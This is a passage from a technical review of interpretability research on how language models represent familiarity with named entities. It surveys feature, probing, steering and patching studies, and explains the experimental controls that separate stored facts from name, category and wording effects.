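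Altering the model's weights so that no component could write in the direction of the unknown-entity feature made refusals much rarer. This suggests that the model normally uses this direction when it refuses. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals at all.

The steering vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states they were added to. Steering this strongly can make a model do something other than refuse or answer. When asked where Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B first answered "Berlin, Germany", then declined at a strength of 200. At 500, which is within the range used in the main experiment, it replied that he was a professional soccer player.

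The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that extract attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the known-entity feature increased it. The evidence is less consistent in Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

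This complicates the use of invented names as a baseline. Subtracting the hidden state for an invented Swedish name from the one for Lindgren leaves a signal of familiarity as well as any stored facts. If adding the difference to another prompt's hidden state changes the answer, that may be only because later attention heads attend more to the name.

### Why a half-familiar name can lead to a confident error

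Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximation of the model in which 30 million features replace the MLP neurons, followed how these features influence one another, and tested the resulting explanations on the original model. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. For Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". They explain the difference as follows:

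1. Features that respond to any chat request activate a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. The tokens of a name activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the default.
3. If the model recognises the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups, and the model answers.

When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed these features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

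The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it responded that it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known" features, though less strongly than Jordan's did. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too.

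Suppose, using invented figures, that the default adds 4 to a refusal score, familiarity with a name is subtracted from it, and the model declines to answer if the result is above zero. If familiarity is 9 for Jordan, 5 for Karpathy and 1 for Batson, the scores are −5, −1 and 3. The model answers about Karpathy because his name is familiar enough, but being familiar with his name doesn't give it the title of a paper. It has to produce a title anyway, and a famous paper from his field is a plausible guess.

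Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes such errors to the model recognising a name but knowing nothing else about the person. The Karpathy example is slightly different because the model apparently knows his field and lacks only the fact that answers the question.

This explanation rests on a few selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline to answer about Jordan, so other parts of the model must be involved.

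### Predicting how many questions a model will get right

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, replace the division into known and unknown with a score. Their method, KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities), predicts the share of questions about an entity that a model will answer correctly, before the model has written anything:

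1. Run the model on "This document describes" followed by the name, and record the hidden state at the last name token in three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through.
2. Rescale each number in these states to lie between 0 and 1 across the entities, and average the three states into a single list, z.
3. Multiply each number in z by a learned weight, add up the results and convert the sum x into a prediction between 0 and 1.

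predicted accuracy = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 entities from PopQA, with an average of 5.3 questions each. They learned the weights on 65% of the entities and tested the predictions on another 20%. In the first version of the paper, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.58–0.68 in six models with up to 13 billion parameters. The correlation between accuracy and popularity, measured by views of the entity's Wikipedia page, was only 0.25–0.32. Squaring these correlations shows that KEEN accounts for 34–46% of the variation in accuracy and popularity for 6–10%.

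The comparison with popularity may overstate KEEN's advantage. Gottesman and Geva use raw page views and measure linear correlation, which a few extremely popular pages can dominate, so the logarithm of the views would probably be a stronger baseline. KEEN might also be detecting the type of entity. If questions about countries are easier than questions about films, recognising that a name belongs to a country helps to predict accuracy.

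In a further experiment, Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia articles about certain entities. KEEN's scores for those entities rose, while its scores for other entities tended to fall. The names and their types had not changed, so it is less likely that KEEN detects only fixed properties of the name. But training on the articles makes the names more familiar as well as teaching the model facts, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

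KEEN gives each entity a single score that doesn't vary by question. Pythia 12B, one of the models in the study, correctly answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington. A perfectly accurate KEEN score would be 0.67, which predicts the total but doesn't show which eight answers were right. The score would also count correct guesses based on the name as knowledge.

### Familiar names and wrong answers in newer models

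Two studies from July 2026 measure familiarity and correct answers separately. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish models, on famous, obscure and invented Polish names. A classifier trained on the models' hidden states separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly in every size, including the smallest (1.5 billion parameters).

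Correct answers depended far more on model size. Of 42 famous athletes, the 1.5B, 4.5B, 7B and 11B models described 0, 2, 10 and 19 correctly in all five attempts. The grading was harsh, and some answers failed because they reached the length limit. Under a more lenient standard, the numbers were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models often identified the person correctly but invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Across all sizes, the models declined to answer in only two of 2,520 responses about famous, obscure and invented athletes.

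The second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), tests 12 models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3, on 1,200 real Polish entities and 240 invented ones. The table gives results for the largest model in each of the four families. Separation is the probability that the classifier scores a random real name above a random invented one (0.5 is chance). The last column is the rank correlation between the classifier's score and popularity, calculated over the real names only.

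| Model | Separation of real and invented names | Correlation with popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.934 | 0.567 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.903 | 0.277 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.871 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.859 | 0.111 |

A classifier that saw only sequences of letters reached 0.786, so part of the separation comes from how the names are spelled. The correlation with popularity is better evidence that the signal reflects training. PLLuM 12B is a version of Mistral NeMo with further training on Polish text, and Mistral NeMo's correlation was only 0.102.

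Recognizing a name doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions about it correctly. Qwen3's hidden states separate real from invented names fairly well, but it gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 real entities. Among real entities, familiarity still helped to predict errors in Bielik and Qwen3 after Brzezinka accounted for popularity and entity type. It is less clear whether familiarity predicts errors better than popularity does. Brzezinka writes that it does for Bielik, but the reported figures favor popularity, with 0.606 for popularity and 0.662 for familiarity on an error measure where lower is better.

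Gemma 4 was the only one of these four models that ever refused to answer, and Brzezinka could steer its refusals in both directions. The steering vector was the average hidden state for well-known athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones. Subtracting it raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding it lowered refusals about the obscure and invented ones from 73% to zero, and the model then fluently invented biographies. Random vectors of the same length never produced refusals, and at these strengths they produced only garbled text. Brzezinka tested the vector on the same 42 athletes per group used to compute it, so the effect on new names could be smaller.

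Each of the other three models gave 1,600 answers and never declined, although their hidden states also differ between real and invented names. Gemma 4 did decline, but far more often about people (52–64% of answers about real people) than about cities (3%). Whether a model declines therefore depends on how developers trained it to behave, as well as on whether it recognises the name.

### Evidence for a particular fact

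To get closer to single facts, Ferrando and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers. They used chat models, left out refusals and looked for features that differ between right and wrong answers just before the answer begins. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best feature distinguished a random correct answer from a random error with a probability of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed. It may detect difficult questions rather than missing facts, since a film's running time is probably harder to recall than its genre.

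The table compares the evidence for each kind of knowledge.

| Result | The name is familiar | The model knows some facts about the entity | The model knows this fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known- and unknown-entity features (Ferrando and colleagues) | Yes | Partly, because the labels depend on correct answers | No |
| Familiar-name circuit (Lindsey and colleagues) | Yes, in a few examples | Not tested | No, as the Karpathy error shows |
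| KEEN (Gottesman and Geva) | Yes | Yes, on average | No |
| Real and invented Polish names (Brzezinka) | Yes, apart from clues in the spelling | Weakly | No |
| Feature for right and wrong answers (Ferrando and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Weakly |

Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers that use a model's hidden states to tell whether an answer came from its memory or from a text in the prompt. The classifiers worked well on three models, but an answer could come from the right source and still be wrong, so tracing an answer to the model's memory doesn't show that it is correct.

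*Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, studies facts that a model holds internally but doesn't state. It compares answers to the same question, so the name's familiarity is the same for every answer. For example, a model might write "Stockholm" when asked where in Sweden Lindgren was born, while a score computed from its hidden states ranks Vimmerby, the correct town, above Stockholm, Uppsala and Lund. An accuracy test would count this fact as unknown. Lindgren's Swedish-sounding name can't explain the ranking, because all four places are Swedish. A loose association between "Lindgren" and "Vimmerby" still could, because the town has a theme park based on her books and the two names often appear together.

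## Controls that distinguish knowledge from names, categories and wording

Several studies that compare known names with unknown ones train a classifier, called a probe, on a model's hidden states. The name, its category or the wording of the prompt may explain a probe's success just as well as stored facts do. The same is true when a contrast vector changes a model's answer. The table lists controls that help separate these explanations.

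| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| A probe trained on random labels | The probe has memorised the names |
| A vector for another entity of the same category | The effect comes from the category |
| A random vector of equal length | Any disturbance of that size has the effect |
| A question about a relation that played no part in making the vector | The vector contains the answer to one question, or its wording |
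| Another name for the same entity (an alias) | The effect depends on how the name is spelled |
| A comparison of altered and ordinary hidden states | The vector pushes the model into states it never normally reaches |
| An attempt to regenerate the name from the vector | The vector only stands in for the name |
| A description without a name | The effect requires the name to be in the prompt |
| A model that never learned the facts | The effect occurs without the knowledge |

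### Control tasks for probes

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read birth countries from the hidden states of 1,000 names, and the same names appear again in the test. The probe may have memorised a country for each name without finding anything the model knows about the person. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. A second probe of the same design learns random labels, so each name would get a random country and keep it throughout. The measure is

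selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe predicts 90% of the real countries correctly and 85% of the randomly assigned ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and most of its accuracy could come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang compared probes that label parts of speech and found that linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy.

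A probe's success on random labels may also depend on the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) presents a method that labelled about 94% of parts of speech correctly but got 74% of the random labels right. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. If hidden states keep words clearly apart, any labelling of those words is easy to learn, and the same should apply to names. Low selectivity therefore doesn't settle whether the probe or the hidden states explain the success on random labels, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it the same way.

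Testing the probe on new names prevents memorisation, but the probe can still use the fact that a name looks Swedish. A stricter control shuffles the real labels within groups that share such a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will produce a successful patch. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. When the control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, all 50 main probes still did better than their controls. The average advantage was 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For birthplaces, one could shuffle the towns among authors with Swedish-looking names, and if the real probe still does better than the control, nationality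 can't be the reason.

### Controls for patching and steering

A vector for another entity of the same category shows how much of an effect comes from the category. Yona and colleagues used this kind of control when they activated another entity's neuron, as did Chen and colleagues when they transferred the neutral change for a different pair of names. The more the two entities have in common, the more explanations the control can rule out. For example, comparing Astrid Lindgren's vector with Selma Lagerlöf's can show whether an effect comes from being a Swedish author, which a comparison with Donald Trump's can't.

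A random vector is a weaker control. It must have the same length as the real vector, because longer vectors have larger effects. But in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the random vector hardly moves the state along any direction the model uses. If the real vector has a larger effect than the random one, its direction matters, but that direction could still represent Sweden, authors or the letters of a name.

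A vector may contain only the answer to the prompt it came from. For example, a late state from a question about JDeveloper's programming language probably contains "Java". Test questions can detect this by asking about a different relation, such as Lindgren's birthplace when the vector comes from a prompt about her books.

Aliases test whether the effect depends on spelling. If the model has learned that Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens are the same man, a vector for either name should help with the same questions. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* that a model can retain a person's identity without the exact name. They asked Qwen3-8B to copy names from a prompt, but stopped the other words from attending to the name. The model often gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien".

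Even a vector that passes these tests may work by creating hidden states that never occur in ordinary use. Grant and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* for three kinds of intervention: patching along an average difference, sparse autoencoders, and a method called DAS that learns which directions to swap. They used the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three, the altered states were further from natural states than one sample of natural states was from another. The average-difference result is most relevant here because contrast vectors work in much the same way. Researchers can make the same comparison for a contrast vector and reduce its strength if the altered states fall outside the normal range.

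### Where a fact is found and where editing works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that knowing the layer where causal tracing locates a fact is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit to change that fact.

An edit can change a model's answer at a layer that doesn't store the fact, because a hidden state is a running sum of the layers' outputs. Suppose layer 6 adds 2 to the score for "Sweden", and a researcher edits layer 12 so that it adds 5 to the score for "Norway". The model now answers "Norway", although layer 12 never stored the original fact and layer 6 still does. Conversely, editing layer 6 might fail because other layers can also supply the fact, as Hochman and colleagues found for most of the facts they tested. Similarly, the layer where steering with a contrast vector has the strongest effect need not be the layer that stores the facts.

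### Reading the name from the vector

Like Jane Austen's vector, any contrast vector may work only as a substitute for the name, so it helps to check whether the name can still be read from it. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, developed a method for regenerating names, which they call the Entity Lens:

1. Record the hidden state at the last token of a name, at one layer.
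2. Insert it at the model's input, where the vector for an ordinary token would go.
3. Add a learned vector that serves as an instruction to write the name. Each layer has its own instruction vector, and the language model itself doesn't change.
4. Compare the model's output with the original name.

The best models exactly regenerated up to 65% of the names in a collection of news texts. As a control, Phi-2, one of the best models, was tested on random three-token sequences and regenerated only 9% of them. So the last token's state holds more about a name than about arbitrary preceding words. A name's frequency in a large text collection mattered more than its number of tokens. Phi-2's success rate rose from 64% to 93% when it could also see the original sentence, since it could then copy the name. The percentages without the sentence are lower bounds because "New York City" counts as an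 error if the text used "NYC".

Morand and colleagues also found that averaging the hidden states of all the name tokens, or passing them through a learned transformation, made names easier to regenerate but made it harder to recover a landmark's country. With the unmodified state of the last token, a linear transformation learned from 50 examples gave the right country for 74% of landmarks. Information about an entity's name can therefore vary somewhat independently of information about its relations, although a landmark's country is an easy relation and may not represent facts in general.

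The lens's instruction vector was trained on whole hidden states, so one would have to train it on differences before applying the lens to a contrast vector. If the lens can then regenerate "Astrid Lindgren", the name may be enough to explain the contrast vector's effects. The contrast vector may also contain facts, so the next step is to remove the directions that reveal the name and test whether the effects remain. A failure to regenerate the name is weaker evidence, because the contrast vector may still identify Lindgren in a form that the lens can't read.

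### Descriptions without a name

The opposite control identifies the entity without using any tokens from its name, for example by describing Lindgren as "the author who created Pippi Longstocking". If this description's vector also helps the model answer where she was born, the effect doesn't require her name in the prompt. The description must not reveal the answer, so "the Swedish author" would be unsuitable for a question about her country.

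Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, examined whether such descriptions produce information about the missing name. The study used 200 everyday objects and three small models: Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. Most objects had a definition, a paraphrase and a dictionary entry, which made nine combinations of model and description type. Each model read a description followed by "This object is called", and three tests looked for the name:

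- **Similarity:** is the hidden state at "called" closer to the state for the right name than to those for ten other names of similar familiarity and length? The score is 1 if the right name comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.
- **Patchscopes:** does the model name the object when its hidden state replaces a placeholder in a separate prompt?
- **Patching:** does the name become more likely when states from the description replace those in a prompt that says nothing useful about the object?

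All nine combinations met a rule fixed in advance, which required patching and at least one of the other tests to succeed at nearby layers. In each case, the other test that succeeded was similarity. Its average score at the best layer was between 0.73 and 0.91, compared with 0.27 for chance. Patchscopes stayed between 0.29 and 0.35.

The patching results depend heavily on how many states the experiment copies. The table gives the gains in the name's log-probability halfway through the layers. The first row covers all nine combinations, and the second covers only the definitions.

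| States copied | Gain over descriptions of other objects | Gain over a description of a similar object |
|---|---|---|
| Every token of the description | 6.8 to 16.6 nats | 0.8 to 3.9 nats |
| The last token only | 0.06 to 0.15 nats | −0.20 to −0.01 nats |

Copying every token is almost the same as copying the description into the new prompt, where the remaining layers can derive the name. Copying only the last token better tests whether a single state already contains the name, and halfway through the layers there is little sign that it does. Three-quarters of the way through, copying the last token alone gave gains of 4.6 to 13.1 nats over other objects, but by then the name was also becoming readable as the model's next word.

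The similar object also shows why a control should come from the same category. Three-quarters of the way through Phi-3-mini, copying a whole definition did 1.11 nats better than copying descriptions of other objects, but only 0.03 nats better than copying the description of a similar object. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the kind of object.

These results may not carry over to people, because a description of Lindgren leaves out most facts about her, while a good definition of an umbrella covers most of what matters about umbrellas. Larger models may also behave differently. AI agents wrote the descriptions, ran the experiments and drafted the paper, and the author made the methodological decisions.

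This control requires a prompt that omits the name from the start, because a description placed after a name can take in information from it. He and colleagues placed phrases such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" and then prevented the end of the prompt from attending to the name. The model usually failed to name Einstein, but it succeeded more often with the phrase than without it, even though "a physicist" also fits Newton. Incorrect descriptions didn't help, and "a human" hardly did, so the words "a physicist" had evidently taken in some information about Einstein from his name.

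### When a model puts hidden states into words

Patchscopes is one of several methods in which a model, called a verbaliser, describes hidden states in words. The verbaliser may be a copy of the model under study or a different model. Either way, its description can include facts from its own training rather than from the hidden state. For example, it could write "born in Vimmerby" when given a hidden state that only identifies Lindgren.

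Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, first checked whether verbalisers need hidden states. They asked six kinds of question, such as what currency a country uses or what sport an athlete plays. The baseline model received the original text and the question but no hidden states. LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions about the hidden states of a whole text, while Patchscopes uses a single state and no training. The table gives average accuracy.

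| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, no hidden states | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither method did better on average than reading the text. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states and answered the questions from the reconstruction. For currencies, this matched LIT's accuracy of 0.79. A verbaliser could therefore answer by recovering the input and using its own knowledge, but this result doesn't prove that verbalisers do so.

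In a further experiment, Li and colleagues trained the model under study on facts that couldn't have been in the verbaliser's training data. These were profiles of invented people, in three versions. The first gave people attributes, such as country and favourite food, that fitted their names. The second shuffled these attributes among the people, and the third used invented attributes.

When the attributes fitted the names, LIT named the right country for 72% of the people. This does not by itself show that LIT was reading stored facts, because a model that had never trained on the profiles got 36% from the text alone. With shuffled attributes, LIT's accuracy fell from 42% to 1% for favourite board games and from 33% to 6% for music. The verbalisers' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the model had learned. With made-up attributes, LIT and Patchscopes scored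 zero.

The hidden states did contain some of the missing information. On a larger set of made-up profiles, a linear probe identified the attributes with 25% accuracy, where chance was 10%. Both verbalisers still scored zero, even though LIT's had been trained on made-up profiles. A verbaliser can therefore miss facts that are in a hidden state, as well as output facts that aren't. This makes the near-chance Patchscopes scores in *Before the Word* weak evidence against the similarity results.

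### Models whose knowledge researchers control

With invented facts, researchers know what the model has and hasn't read about them, which no control on an ordinary model can establish. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to invent events and write about each in several styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the events, then tried to answer them without the documents. The multiple-choice tests used only the questions it couldn't answer, which removed those that a strong model can guess from the wording.

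Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. The models then answered more questions about the invented events correctly, while training on web text alone had no such effect. But accuracy rose almost as much for invented events kept out of the training data. The researchers conclude that they can't cleanly separate learning the facts from learning what the invented documents are typically like.

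Comparing a model before and after training is therefore not enough. One could train two copies of a model, each on a different half of the invented events, and ask both about every event. If one copy answers 60% of the questions about its own half correctly and the other answers 50% of the same questions correctly, only 10 percentage points depend on having read about those events. One could also use the two copies to compute contrast vectors for the same name in the same sentence, so that only the training differs.

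In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) removed facts about real entities by replacing names in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184, numbered afresh in each document. They trained models from scratch on this text and, for comparison, trained the same models on the original text. At 1.7 billion parameters, replacing the names lowered accuracy on LAMA without supporting text from 33.8% to 3.7%. With supporting text, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 45.6%, so the low score doesn't reflect a general failure to answer questions.

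The model could still use some of its knowledge, because the software missed an estimated 10–13% of the names, and Cohen and colleagues kept dates, numbers and pronouns. A description such as "the 44th President" can also identify someone without naming them.

These models have a more basic limitation as a control for contrast vectors, because the questions are anonymised in the same way. The model receives a placeholder instead of "Astrid Lindgren" and can't use her name to infer that she was Swedish. The 3.7% therefore mostly reflects wording, category and common answers, without any help from the name. A control for name-based guesses needs a model that receives ordinary names but wasn't trained on text about the person.

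### One entity through all the controls

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a small model has stored the fact that Astrid Lindgren was born in Vimmerby. Her contrast vector is the model's hidden state after "Tell me about Astrid Lindgren" minus the average for other Swedish authors. She adds this vector at X in "X was born in the town of" and measures how much the log-probability of "Vimmerby" rises relative to other Swedish towns. She uses other authors to choose the layer and strength, and the altered states stay within the normal range.

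| Test | Gain for "Vimmerby" (nats) |
|---|---|
| Lindgren's vector | 3.0 |
| Random vector of equal length | 0.1 |
| Selma Lagerlöf's vector | 0.3 |
| Vector for an invented Swedish name | 0.2 |
| Lindgren's vector, made from a prompt about her books | 2.7 |
| Vector for "Astrid Ericsson", her birth name | 1.8 |
| Vector for "the author who created Pippi Longstocking" | 2.2 |
| Lindgren's vector without the directions that reveal her name | 0.6 |
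| Lindgren's vector, with "X died in the town of" as the question | 1.0 |
| Lindgren's vector in a model trained without any text about her | 0.2 |

The random vector and the vectors for Lagerlöf and the invented name have little effect, so the gain doesn't come from disturbing the model in general or from naming just any Swedish author. The vector from the prompt about Lindgren's books works nearly as well as the original, so the gain probably doesn't come from merely copying the town from a question about her birth. Her birth name, "Astrid Ericsson", and the description also work, so the effect doesn't depend on the word "Lindgren". The gain is smaller for her birth name, which could mean that the model has rarely seen it.

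The gain falls from 3.0 to 0.6 when the researcher removes the directions that reveal the name, so most of the effect depends on identifying Lindgren, after which later layers can supply the town. The description's gain of 2.2 is consistent with this. If the lens also regenerates "Astrid Lindgren" from the description's vector, the model has identified her from the description. Decoding "Vimmerby" from her vector with Patchscopes would add little evidence, because later layers could supply the town once she is identified. A probe choosing among ten Swedish towns would pick Vimmerby by chance one time in ten, so testing its selectivity requires many authors.

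The question about Lindgren's death detects a loose association between her and Vimmerby. She died in Stockholm, yet her vector still raises "Vimmerby" by 1.0 nats on this question, perhaps because texts about her often mention the town. Subtracting this leaves 2.0 nats specific to the question about her birth. In the model trained without text about her, the whole gain is only 0.2 nats, so at least 1.8 of those 2.0 nats depend on the first model's training text about Lindgren.
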